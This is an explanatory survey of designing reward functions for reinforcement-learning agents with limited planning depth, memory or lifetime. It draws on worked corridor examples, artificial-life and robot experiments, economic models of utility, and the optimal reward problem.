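# Designing reward functions for reinforcement-learning agents with limited computation or memory

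## Reward, fitness and the limits of an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over time it shifts its behaviour towards what brings more reward. A designer has to write the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers. Most designers reward only the outcome they want, for example by giving one point for winning a game and nothing for anything else.

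An agent that can work out the best behaviour needs no reward other than the designer's own goal. Real agents often can't work it out, because they look only a few moves ahead, keep no record of what they saw a minute ago, or run out of time before they have learned much. Such an agent may serve its designer better if it is rewarded for something other than the designer's goal. Evolution seems to have produced something similar, since animals pursue food, warmth and novelty but rarely offspring as such. Research on the idea draws on artificial life, economics and machine learning, and much of its formal vocabulary dates from 2009 to 2012.

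### How an agent learns and plans

At each step, the agent receives an observation from its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns the next observation and a reward. The history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation, and learning is a search for a better policy.

In a toy task, three places lie in a row: S, A and B. The agent starts in S, where it can "take" a reward of 1, which ends the task, or "go" to A for no reward. From A it can go on to B or back to S. From B it can go back to A or "finish", which ends the task with a reward of 10. The best policy is to go to B and finish, earning 10.

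Most agents maximise a discounted sum of their rewards, called the return, in which a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the reward of 10 at the end of the corridor is worth 0.99 × 0.99 × 10 = 9.801 to an agent standing in S. Discounting keeps endless sums finite and favours reaching rewards sooner. The discount factor belongs to the agent, and the measure of its fitness need not include one. In the simulations in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, by Barto, Singh and Lewis, agents learned with γ = 0.99 while looking for food in boxes, but their fitness, the score for a whole life, was the undiscounted amount of food eaten. Fitness in this sense is any function that turns a complete history into one number, and it need not resemble a sum of rewards.

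The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy, and the value function assigns a value to each state. People new to the field often confuse value with reward. The agent receives reward at each step under a rule that, in the simplest case, stays fixed throughout its life. Value is a forecast of future reward that the agent has to learn, and the same agent with the same reward function will learn different values in different environments.

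Q-learning, which Chris Watkins developed in 1989, learns such forecasts without any picture of how the environment works. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a: its estimate of the return if it takes a in s and behaves as well as possible afterwards. When the action leads to a new state s′ with reward r, the agent moves the entry a little way towards what it has just seen:

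Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, often 0.1, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent usually picks the action with the highest entry, but sometimes picks one at random to keep exploring.

The rule is slow to pass information about rewards back to earlier states. If the table starts with all zeros and α = 0.1, the first run to the end of the corridor raises the entry for "finish" in B to 1. The second run raises the entry in A to 0.099. The third raises the entry for "go" in S to less than 0.01, whereas a single try of "take" would have raised the entry for that option to 0.1. Early in training, a Q-learner in this corridor therefore prefers the small reward, and it needs many more runs before it stops doing so.

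A planning agent works differently. It learns a model of the environment and uses the model to look ahead. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Michigan, describes a simple version that recurs throughout this research. The agent counts how often action a in state s has led to each next state s′, and treats the observed proportion T(s′ | s, a) as the probability. It then computes, for a planning depth of n steps,

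Qₙ(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Qₙ₋₁(s′, a′)], with Q₀ = 0,

where the sum runs over all possible next states and R is the reward function. It takes the action with the highest Qₙ, chooses at random between ties, and plans afresh after the next step. The condition Q₀ = 0 matters a good deal: whatever lies beyond the n-th step counts for nothing. At depth 0 every action ties and the agent wanders at random. Greater depth costs computation, and the cost climbs fast. A planner that follows every branch with five actions to choose from has 390,625 action sequences to examine at depth 8.

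Both methods assume that the agent's observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. If it does not, the task is partially observable. For example, if the agent's sensor gave the same reading in A and B, an agent that used only the latest reading could not know whether to walk on or finish. The thorough remedy is to keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each place the agent might be in, and update it after every observation. Sorg notes that there are often far more belief states than real states, so this takes more computation, and many practical agents do without it.

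### Judging and guiding

A reward function ordinarily does two jobs. It judges the agent, because the designer scores the agent by the reward it collects. It also guides the agent, because the learning rule or the planner runs on those same numbers. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, call the jobs evaluation and guidance and give each its own utility. For a history h of length |h|, with hₜ the history up to step t,

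objective utility = (1/|h|) Σ Rᴼ(hₜ), and guidance utility = (1/|h|) Σ R(hₜ).

The objective reward, Rᴼ, expresses what the designer wants, and the agent reward, R, is the function the agent learns or plans from. The designer cares about the objective utility, while the agent tries to increase the guidance utility. Designers conventionally set R equal to Rᴼ, usually without saying so. If the two rewards can differ, the designer faces the optimal reward problem of finding which R in a set of candidates leads this particular agent to the highest expected fitness.

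The designer may legitimately change the reward function R because it is a design choice, like the learning rate or the planning depth. Textbook diagrams show the reward arriving from the environment, as if from an outside critic, but Sorg argues that such a critic rarely exists. Designers build the part that turns sensor readings into reward along with the rest of the machine.

Long-standing advice holds that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, since a program that earns points for captures may take pieces and lose the game. Sorg uses the same game to argue for a bonus for taking the opposing queen. A win is a single signal at the end of a long sequence of moves, which makes it hard for a planner to reach and hard for a learner to use, while the queen bonus comes sooner. Both points are sound, but they apply to different programs. A program that can search every line to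 checkmate doesn't need the queen bonus and might be misled by it. A program that searches only five moves ahead will seldom find a win, so it needs some other basis for preferring one position to another.

Work on reward for bounded agents mostly takes the objective reward as correct and asks whether the agent should still pursue something else. This question is easily confused with a more familiar problem, which is that designers often fail to state what they want, so the objective reward itself is wrong. Sorg gives the example of a self-driving car that drives on the shoulder of the road because nobody thought to penalise it.

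### What holds agents back

Changing a limited agent's reward can help only if the agent's failures have some pattern that the designer can exploit, so the kind of limit matters. It is not obvious that such a change would help, because an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will presumably be bad at maximising another, as Sorg concedes before arguing the contrary.

Planning depth is the easiest limit to study because an experimenter can increase it one step at a time. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) simulates a bird in a small grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. From the worst position, the bird must look eight steps ahead for its plan to include a worm. If it looks less far ahead from there, every objective reward in its plan is zero, so that reward gives it no reason to prefer any direction.

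An agent that plans well can still fail because of its memory, or more generally because of how it represents its situation. In a second version of the grid, the bird cannot see the worm until it stands on the same square. It can plan as far ahead as it likes, but it keeps no record of which corridors it has searched since its last meal, and with the objective reward it tends to search one spot repeatedly.

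An agent's model may also be wrong. In the Windy World, another of these grids, a fan blows air away from the worm. On the fan's square, 95 per cent of the bird's moves fail and carry it backwards. The bird's model has a built-in assumption that where the bird lands does not depend on where the worm is, which is false only on that square. The bird therefore keeps trying to push through the wind, although the longer route is quicker. More planning with the same model would not fix this.

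Large tasks require coarse function approximation. When the state consists of continuous quantities, an agent cannot store a separate Q-value for every state, so it has to group similar states together. Sorg and colleagues used the acrobot, a standard test in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line. Its state is two angles and two velocities, and their agent divided each of these into a fixed number of bins. Using few bins lets the agent generalize quickly across many states, but also forces it to treat alike some states that call for different actions. Unlike with planning depth, the best number of bins is not obvious in advance.

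The last kind of limit is a short life. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, worms are easy to find, and eating one gives a reward of 0.04. A fish gives a reward of 1, but to catch it the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it. An agent that already knew how to fish would do so from the first step. A Q-learner takes about 12,000 steps to learn, even with a reward that encourages fishing, so if it lives for only 10,000 steps, it does better to eat worms.

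These examples share no single mathematical form, though a formal definition exists for one part of the matter, memory. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, begin with an agent in the most general sense, any function from histories to probabilities over actions. The agent is bounded if four ingredients suffice to reproduce it:

- a finite set of internal states;
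- one of these as the starting state;
- a policy that gives action probabilities for each internal state;
- an update rule that computes the next internal state from the current one, the last action and the newest observation.

Internal state here means everything the program stores, including its network weights and learning rule, and the agent's size is the number of possible internal states. Because that number is finite, the agent cannot remember arbitrarily long histories. Abel and colleagues note that the definition covers every agent implemented so far that has no source of true randomness, including the game-playing systems DQN and MuZero.

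This definition is too wide to separate agents that cope with their limits from agents that don't. It also doesn't restrict the time an agent may spend on each decision, so a policy that needed a year of computation per move would qualify. Reward design needs a relative definition, under which an agent is bounded if its computation, memory, knowledge or lifetime keeps it from behaving optimally for the reward it receives. The same planner can then be bounded in one task and not in another. For example, looking three steps ahead is hopelessly inadequate for chess but sufficient in the corridor.

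### The corridor by hand

In this example, the planner has a correct model of the corridor and a discount factor of 0.99, while the designer counts the undiscounted objective reward.

At depth 1, the agent in S compares 1 for "take" with 0 for "go" and takes the 1. At depth 2, its plan reaches B, but the reward for finishing is one action further on, so "go" is still worth 0 and the agent takes the 1 again. At depth 3, its plan includes the reward of 10, so "go" is worth 9.801 and the agent walks to A. From there, going on is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, well above anything it can get by turning back, so it continues and earns 10, as does every deeper planner.

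The designer now adds a bonus of 2 to the agent reward for the action "go" in S and changes nothing else. The depth-1 agent compares 1 with 2 and chooses "go". In A it sees no reward in either direction, so it picks at random. If it returns to S, the bonus leads it to choose "go" again. It eventually reaches B, sees the 10 and finishes, taking five steps on average instead of the minimum of three. The depth-2 agent also leaves S for the bonus, but it can see the 10 from A, so it goes directly there. The bonus doesn't change the depth-3 agent's behaviour, because going back from A is worth only 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, while going on is worth 9.9.

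At depth 4, the bonus keeps the agent from finishing. An agent in A can now consider four actions in sequence: return to S, take "go" and collect its bonus, move on to B, and finish. The first action earns nothing, and the other three are worth 2 + 9.801 = 11.801 from S. Returning to S is therefore worth 0.99 × 11.801 = 11.68 from A, while going on to B is worth 9.9. The agent returns to S, collects the bonus on its way back to A, and then makes the same choice again. It never reaches B, so it earns 0 by the designer's count.

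| Planning depth | Objective reward earned without the bonus | Objective reward earned with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10, after some random steps at A |
| 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 or more | 10 | 0 |

So changing the reward can make up for a bounded agent's limits. The bonus raises what the two shallow planners earn from 1 to 10, the maximum here, without increasing their planning depth. In S, the depth-1 agent still doesn't plan far enough to reach the 10. The designer looked ahead instead and built the result into the reward, which is easy in a corridor with three places but may not be elsewhere.

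The right change to the reward depends on how the agent is limited, however, as Sorg and colleagues also conclude from their experiments. The deep planners had no shortfall for the bonus to correct, so it only harmed them. Their shuttling is not a planning mistake, because it earns the most under the reward they were given. With unlimited depth, going back and forth forever is worth 2 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 100.5, from S, against 11.8 for collecting the bonus once and then finishing.

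Reducing the bonus on this action does not solve the problem. The bonus must exceed 1 to move the depth-1 or depth-2 agent out of S, but it must stay below 0.199, the point at which the bonus plus 9.801 reaches 10, to keep the depth-4 agent from turning back in A. Such loops also occur outside this toy example. Sorg recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm, in 1998, gave a simulated cyclist a small reward for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away, and the bicycle went round in circles. Potential-based shaping removes the incentive to loop by rewarding progress and penalising retreat in a way that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the designer then has to assign a value to each state.

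## Evolved goals in artificial life and in economics, 1991 to 2008

In the corridor example, a designer who could see the whole task picked the bonus by hand. Natural selection works without a designer, yet it has produced animals whose goals guide them well enough to leave descendants. Around 1990, researchers in artificial life, who build simulated organisms to study biology, began to ask whether a simulated population could evolve its own rewards in the same way. Economists reached the question later, when they tried to explain why people care about so many things besides having children.

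### Inherited goals and learned actions

Ackley and Littman (1991), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, filled a simulated landscape with creatures that learn during their lives without being given a reward. Each creature has two small neural networks. The evaluation network turns what the creature senses into a single number for how good its situation is, and the action network turns the same input into a move. A creature inherits the weights of both networks, but only the action network's weights change after birth, so the evaluation network works as a set of inborn goals.

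Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe these creatures' world as a flat grid with food, predators and hiding places. A creature dies if it runs out of energy or a predator kills it. Once it has stored enough energy, it can reproduce by copying its genome, with random mutations, or by combining its genome with a neighbour's. No formula scores the creatures, so they have no objective reward to learn from. A genome is fit if its carriers keep reproducing.

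The creature has to make its own reward. At each step it evaluates its present situation and subtracts its evaluation of the previous one:

rₜ = E(xₜ) − E(xₜ₋₁)

Here x is the sensory input and E is the output of the evaluation network. The learning rule makes the last action more likely in similar circumstances if the difference is positive, and less likely if it is negative. For example, a creature may inherit from its parents the goal of being near food, in the form of a positive weight on nearby food. Any step that brings a plant closer then raises E, and after enough such steps the creature learns to walk towards plants.

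This reward has the same form as potential-based shaping with a discount factor of 1, except that it isn't added to an objective reward. Over a lifetime, the rewards sum to the last evaluation minus the first, because the evaluations in between cancel. For a far-sighted agent that maximised this sum, only the final evaluation would matter, so it could go hungry for most of its life without reducing its total reward. Ackley and Littman's creatures don't have this problem because their learning rule credits only the action just taken. For such a short-sighted learner, a signal that the last step was an improvement is about the most useful reward.

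The 1991 paper left out the learning rates and a formal description of the network inputs, so nobody could rerun it exactly. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and chose values for what was missing. The grid is 100 by 100 squares. A creature sees up to four squares in each of the four directions, while predators see six. A full energy store holds 100 units and each move uses 0.3, so a creature that finds nothing to eat starves after about 330 moves. Trees hide it from predators, but it can't feed while it sits in one. These creatures have most of the limits that matter for this report, including short sight, almost no memory and a short life.

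### How long the populations lasted

Ackley and Littman compared populations that both evolved and learned with populations that did only one or the other. Their measure was roughly the average time until a population died out. According to Mitchell and Forrest, populations that did both performed best, those that only learned did nearly as well, and those that only evolved did much worse. The original paper reported no error bars or statistical tests.

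The reconstruction supplies them. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials for each kind of population and stopped every trial at 2,000 steps.

| Population | Mean survival in steps | Trials still alive at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 133 |
| Random walk | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

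The three original populations rank in the same order as in 1991. The gap of 61 steps between the first two rows is nearly six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Surprisingly, evolution alone did worse than walking at random. This may be partly because the cap of 2,000 steps gives selection little time to work, whereas Ackley and Littman followed one population for millions of steps.

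Learning alone also does surprisingly well. In those populations nothing passes from parent to child, so the creatures learn towards goals that arose by chance. A rough count suggests this may be because random weights produce useful goals more often than useful reactions, at least in simple networks. To value nearby plants in all four directions, a one-layer evaluation network needs four weights with the right sign, which random signs give once in 16 tries. To walk towards plants, the action network has to set two output bits correctly for each direction. That requires eight weights with the right sign, which random signs give once in 256 tries.

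It is harder to tell from these figures how much the evolved goals contribute. The populations in the first row inherit both their goals and their starting behaviour, while those in the second row inherit neither, so the 61 steps are the combined effect of the two. Separating them would require a population that inherits its evaluation network but starts life with a random action network.

The reconstruction also shows that factors other than goals, such as the form of the policy, can greatly affect survival. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short ordered lists of soft if-then rules. With evolution and learning, the rule-based populations lasted 1,277 steps on average, about 202 more than the neural ones. Rule-based creatures that learned but did not evolve lasted 1,149 steps, which was still longer than neural creatures that did both. In this world, switching to rules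 helped more than adding evolution to the neural networks.

### Goals that selection stops maintaining

Ackley and Littman ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit. It flourished and then died out. Genes recorded during long runs show that the importance of inherited goals changed over time.

Mitchell and Forrest report that in early generations, the genes that made nearness to food feel good hardly varied across the population, while the food-related genes for initial action weights varied a good deal. Low variation usually means that selection is removing mutants, so at this stage creatures born with the wrong goal were probably less likely to survive and reproduce. Later, the action genes became uniform and the goal genes came to vary more. Creatures now approached food from birth, so it mattered less whether they also valued being near it.

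Ackley and Littman read this as a case of the Baldwin effect, an old idea in evolutionary biology. Animals don't pass on what they learn through their genes, but if learning a behaviour keeps them alive, their descendants have time to acquire mutations that make it innate. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had yet fully analysed the Baldwin effect in these populations or measured its strength.

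A 1987 model by Hinton and Nowlan, which Mitchell and Forrest also describe, shows how learning can help evolution by rewarding partial solutions. A network has 20 connections, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings works. Genes can fix a connection, rightly or wrongly, or leave it open, and each network gets 1,000 random guesses at its open connections. A network born with ten correct connections and ten open ones has 1,024 combinations to guess among, and it finds the right one about 62 per cent of the time. Without learning, a network with ten correct connections would score no higher than one with none. In Hinton and Nowlan's runs, evolution found the complete solution only with learning. The queen bonus similarly rewards partial progress in a chess program that can't search as far as checkmate.

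The late stage also has a drawback, which Ackley and Littman called shielding. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo explain it as a good inborn action network protecting a bad learning system from selection. If a creature already acts correctly from birth, mutations can spoil its goals with little immediate harm. The damage shows only when the creature has to learn something again. An evolved goal is therefore reliable only while survival depends on learning from it, and some goals in a very old population might no longer serve any purpose. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ended their trials at 2,000 steps and left both shielding and the Baldwin effect to future work with longer runs.

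### Rewards evolved for robots

By 2008 a group in Japan had applied the idea to physical robots called Cyber Rodents. Each is 22 centimetres long, with wheels, a camera, distance sensors and an infrared port. The robots have to find battery packs to recharge, and they "mate" by exchanging software over infrared.

Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, divided the robots' rewards into two kinds. The extrinsic rewards covered avoiding collisions, capturing batteries and mating. These stand for what a robot has to achieve, and the experimenters fixed them. The intrinsic rewards depended on what the robot saw, such as a battery pack or another robot, and evolution set their sizes. The usual method would add everything up and let the robot maximise the total. Uchibe and Doya gave the two kinds different roles:

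maximise the average intrinsic reward, subject to each average extrinsic reward staying above a set threshold.

The robot pursues the sight of batteries for its own sake, as long as it also catches enough of them. If an evolved reward led the robot to stare at a battery from a distance, it would violate the constraint, and the learning rule would push it back towards catching batteries. In an earlier version of the work, Uchibe and Doya (2007) allowed a robot to mate once it had satisfied some of its constraints. The software then combined or mutated the two partners' reward settings according to their fitness.

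Three robots ran in a field of six by five metres with four obstacles. After about 130 minutes, all of them had learned to forage, and they then caught enough batteries to keep going. They were slow to learn to avoid collisions, which Uchibe and Doya attributed to the learning algorithm. The evolved rewards made the robots approach batteries and each other, as an engineer would have wanted. Without the constraints, however, a robot that maximised its intrinsic reward only wandered. The benefit came from combining the evolved rewards with the constraints, so the experiment does not show that an evolved reward could replace the extrinsic ones. It is also hard to generalise from three robots in one field.

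In the other study of that year, *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2008) gave evolution less freedom by restricting the rewards to potential-based shaping, which does not change the optimal policy. They evolved the potential of each state together with the learning rate, the discount factor and the amount of random exploration. Evolving them jointly makes sense because a robot that discounts heavily gives little weight to a distant goal and needs strong signals along the way, which a robot that discounts less may not need. The group tested the method in simulation on the mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It then transferred rewards evolved in simulation to a real foraging robot.

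In the doctoral thesis that includes this work, Elfwing (2007) gives the aim as speed, both in finding a first solution and in settling on a robust one. Shaping of this kind can only speed up learning. A robot with unlimited time to learn would end up behaving the same way without the evolved potentials, so the limit they address is a short life. Uchibe and Doya's intrinsic rewards can also change the final behaviour, which makes them more powerful and is why they need constraints. In a companion study, *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing and colleagues let evolution alter the reward functions themselves, along with the rule for choosing between basic behaviours. Because they had few robots, they had each one host a subpopulation of virtual agents that took turns controlling it.

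### Why have a utility function at all?

Economists describe a person's choices with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and assume that the person picks the action with the highest expected number. Most take the function as given. Robson (2001) argued in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that it was time to ask where the function comes from, without claiming that taking it as given was wrong.

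The models that followed borrow from the theory of employment contracts. An employer who can't watch an employee work can still choose the pay scheme, and the employee then does whatever pays best. In the evolutionary version, natural selection replaces the employer and the utility function replaces the pay scheme. The comparison is a mathematical device, since selection doesn't plan anything. In reinforcement-learning terms, utility is the agent reward and the expected number of offspring is fitness.

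Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, used a bandit problem to explain why evolution would give individuals utility functions rather than fix their behaviour. An individual repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which yields offspring at random, with probabilities that nobody knows beforehand and that may take any values. For example, a forager might choose between two valleys. An inborn preference for the northern valley helps only where that valley happens to be richer, and the forager's grandchildren may live somewhere else.

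Robson proved that if an individual's utility reflects the rate at which it produces expected offspring, a simple rule of thumb is enough to reach the evolutionary optimum, whatever the probabilities are. The individual needs no beliefs about the probabilities and only has to notice how well each option has done. Robson also proved that if an individual follows any rule that does as well as this one under all possible probabilities, an observer of its choices would have to conclude that it was maximising exactly this utility function, even if nothing inside the individual computes it.

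The limit here is on evolution, which can't adjust inborn behaviour to local conditions. If every forager always faced the same two valleys, a fixed preference would do just as well and the argument for a utility function would fail. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen (2003) objected that Robson's evolutionary scenarios overlook distinctions familiar from other evolutionary work, and that including them would give a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

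Robson's utility function is also just fitness. His argument explains why an animal should have a reward, but not why that reward should differ from the expected number of offspring.

### Why food is worth wanting for itself

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, Evolution and Utility*, argued that evolution gives animals a liking for food and sex because they don't fully understand how the world works. If an animal knew how each meal and each mate affected the number of its descendants, evolution should give it a utility function that values only descendants. It would eat because it could work out that eating helps, and a separate taste for food could only distort its decisions. Real animals lack this knowledge and can't acquire it in one lifetime, because an animal would die before it learned from experience that starvation reduces fertility. Its ancestors' survival provides that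 evidence, and the animal inherits the result as a liking for eating and sex.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, developed the same idea as a division of knowledge between natural selection and the individual. Over a long history, selection has "established" that food is good for fitness, while the individual knows where the food is today. For example, suppose that each unit of food adds 0.02 expected offspring and each unit of warmth adds 0.05. An individual can spend the season on a slope with 12 units of food and 2 of warmth, or in a cave with 4 of food and 5 of warmth. It knows these amounts but not how they affect its fertility. If it values only offspring, it can't rank the two places. If its utility is 0.02 × food + 0.05 × warmth, it gets 0.34 for the slope and 0.33 for the cave, so it chooses the slope, as a fully informed individual would.

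If food becomes so plentiful everywhere that extra units add nothing to fertility, the slope is then worth 0.10 offspring and the cave 0.25, but the individual still goes to the slope. Its inherited weights substitute for knowledge, and they are reliable only in conditions like those in which they evolved.

The example is also simpler than the general case, because each side knows its own part perfectly. In the slides for *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, both sides have partial information, and the utility an action adds no longer depends only on its contribution to fitness. The slides also note an implication that anyone can check, which is that people give up offspring for other goods.

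Samuelson and Swinkels also tried to explain why desires depend on the available options. A salad that looks fine on its own is less appealing next to a grilling steak, although the salad hasn't changed. Standard theory treats such shifts as irrational, because the value of an option should not depend on the alternatives. Samuelson and Swinkels argued that evolution might favour them. The available options carry information about current conditions, and an individual that processes this information badly will misjudge what to do. In their model, evolution can't correct the reasoning directly, but it can partly correct the resulting behaviour by making desires depend on the setting. This also creates temptation, and with it the problem of self-control. If an individual drew the right conclusions from what it saw, it would need no such correction, and there would be no evolutionary reason for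 either the taste for food as such or the pull of the steak.

### Why satisfaction wears off

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, model an individual that understands its options well enough but can only measure them crudely. The individual ranks actions by the happiness it expects from them, subject to two limits. Happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and the individual can't tell two actions apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount.

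Which happiness function then leads to the best choices? Take two ways of gathering fruit, one slightly better than the other, and let f₁(y) and f₀(y) be the probability densities of bringing home the amount y with the better and the worse method. To make the difference as easy to feel as possible, evolution should

maximise ∫ V(y) [f₁(y) − f₀(y)] dy, with 0 ≤ V(y) ≤ 1,

where V is happiness. The solution can be read off. Set V to 1 wherever the better method is the likelier source of y, and to 0 everywhere else. When larger harvests point to the better method, V is a step: full happiness above a certain harvest and none below.

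As a hypothetical example, suppose the two methods yield an average of 50 and 51 kilograms a month, and each method's monthly yield is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 kilograms. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 kilograms, the methods differ in average happiness by 0.01. If it instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 50.5 kilograms, they differ by about 0.08. An individual that can't feel differences below 0.05 will reliably pick the better method with the second function but be indifferent with the first.

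But the step must be in the right place. In a richer valley, where the methods yield 80 and 81 kilograms, a step still fixed at 50.5 makes the individual blissful with either method, so it can't learn which is better. A step at 80.5 separates the methods as well as before. Rayo and Becker conclude that the reference point should follow the best available forecast of what the individual can achieve. The individual gets used to success because its own past results are evidence for the forecast, and it compares itself with its neighbours because the results of others in similar circumstances are evidence too. Happiness keeps returning to its long-run average as the reference point catches up.

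The argument requires limits on both sensitivity and happiness. With perfect sensitivity, any happiness function that preserved the ranking of expected harvests would work, including one with no reference point. With unlimited happiness, evolution could stretch the scale until every difference became noticeable. In either case, habituation would serve no purpose in this model, though it might have other causes. The argument also assumes that the individual already knows the odds of each action and only has to tell the options apart, so it leaves out how anyone learns about them.

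### A simulated test of habituation and comparison

Fifteen years later, *The Pursuit of Happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) put the same two features into agents that do have to learn. Its Q-learners moved through small grid worlds and received a weighted sum of three quantities: the objective reward, the amount by which it exceeded what the agent expected (habituation), and the amount by which it exceeded an aspiration level (comparison). Dubey and colleagues then looked for the weights that led to the most objective reward over a lifetime, which is an instance of the optimal reward problem.

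Agents with the extra terms were less "happy", in that they felt less reward, but they learned faster and outperformed agents with only the objective reward in a wide range of worlds. Comparison produced much of this improvement by making the agents explore. A Q-learner usually starts with zeros in its table. If every reward so far falls short of the aspiration level, the values of the actions it has tried drop below zero, so it switches to untried actions, whose values are still zero. An ordinary Q-learner would settle for the first action that gave a reward. Expectations made comparison more effective, especially where rewards were rare or the world changed during the agent's life.

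A fixed aspiration level gives no advantage to an agent that has finished learning. In a task that never ends, subtracting ρ from every reward lowers the value of every policy by ρ/(1 − γ), which leaves their ranking unchanged. Comparing rewards with an aspiration level therefore helps agents that are still learning and have little time to do so. Rayo and Becker have a different reason for a reference point, since their individual has nothing left to learn. So success in the grid worlds is not evidence that people have a coarse sense of happiness.

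In some simulations, such rewards hurt performance. Agents did badly when comparison went unchecked, because an aspiration level far above anything attainable left them dissatisfied with even the best option. They also did badly when many options were similar, because they spent their lives looking for something better among options that were about equally good.

In tasks that end, a high aspiration level can distort even a perfect planner's choice. In the corridor from the opening example, with γ = 0.99 and no bonus, subtracting an aspiration level of 4 from every reward makes taking the 1 at once worth −3 and walking to the 10 worth about −2.1, so the agent still walks. At a level of 5, the values are −4 and about −5.0. The agent now takes the 1 because the penalty for the extra steps outweighs the gain from the larger reward.

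## The optimal reward problem and its first experiments, 2009 to 2011

Most of the simulated creatures, robots and economic models of the previous two decades gave individuals goals other than fitness itself, but nobody had a general criterion for choosing those goals. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) supplied one by treating the choice as an optimisation problem. The criterion applies to any agent that learns from reward, but does not specify how to search for the best reward function. It also does not use the fixed extrinsic rewards that Uchibe and Doya had kept as constraints on their robots, so an experimenter only has to specify how to score an agent's lifetime.

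### The definition

A year later, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the problem as a single equation. In slightly simplified notation,

r∗ = arg max 𝔼[F(h)], with r ∈ ℛ, E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩.

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the agent, including its learning rule, its memory and every setting except the reward function. A(r) is that agent with reward function r.
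- ℛ is the set of candidate reward functions. It can contain only rewards that the agent is able to compute.
- E is an environment, which chance picks from a set according to the probabilities P.
- h is the history of one whole life of A(r) in E. The same agent can have different histories in the same environment, because of random events and random exploration.
- F(h) is the fitness of that history, a single number.
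- 𝔼 is the average over both kinds of chance, the choice of environment and the course of the life in it.
- arg max picks the candidate with the highest average. The result, r∗, is the optimal reward.

To apply this definition to the corridor from the opening example, let A be the planner that looks one step ahead, and let ℛ contain two rewards: the objective reward alone, and the objective reward plus a bonus of 2 for leaving S. If the 10 is always at the end of the corridor, the expected fitness is 1 without the bonus and 10 with it, so the bonus is optimal. Suppose instead that finishing earns 10 in a fraction p of corridors and nothing in the rest. The planner can't see the end from S, so the bonus makes it leave in every corridor and give up the 1. Its expected fitness is then 10p, so the bonus is optimal only if p exceeds 0.1. The bonus is never optimal for the planner that looks four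 steps ahead, because that planner earns nothing with it.

The set of candidate rewards, ℛ, must include the objective reward, which Singh and colleagues call the fitness-based reward. This reward adds up to the agent's fitness over its lifetime. For example, if fitness is the number of children, the agent gets 1 for each birth. Because ℛ includes this reward, the optimal reward can't do worse than it and may do better.

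The 2009 definition let the reward depend only on the agent's current state, which had to contain everything relevant to what happened next. The 2010 definition let the reward depend on the whole history and allowed partially observable environments, which that year's foraging experiments required.

Sorg restated the problem for an engineer who builds one machine for one environment:

R∗ = arg max 𝔼[U(h)], with R ∈ ℛ and h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩.

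Here G is the agent, M is the environment, and U(h) is the objective return, which a designer computes by accumulating the objective reward over the history h. This formulation replaces evolution with the designer and the distribution of environments with a single environment. It is just as general, because a single environment can begin with a random choice among several worlds.

The searches covered only a coarse selection of candidate rewards, so the "optimal" reward in these experiments is the best of those tried, not necessarily the best possible. Singh and colleagues say that none of their arguments requires the true optimum, only rewards that do better than others.

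### One search inside another

Solving the problem takes two searches, one nested in the other. In the inner search, the agent learns good behaviour under a given reward. The outer search compares rewards. To score one candidate, the experimenter draws an environment, runs an agent with an initially untrained Q-table for its full lifetime with the candidate reward, and computes the fitness of the resulting history. The experimenter repeats this for many environments and averages the fitness values.

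Singh and colleagues expected the reward to capture what is the same in every environment, so that no agent has to discover it again, while each agent learns during its life what varies between environments. The agent's own design is also the same in every environment, so the reward can adapt to the agent's weaknesses as well as to the rules of the world.

A world called Hungry-Thirsty shows this division. It is a six-by-six grid with internal walls. Food is in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and both stay there for the agent's 75,000-step life. The agent gains one unit of fitness for each step it isn't hungry, and hunger returns one step after it eats. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, and after it drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step.

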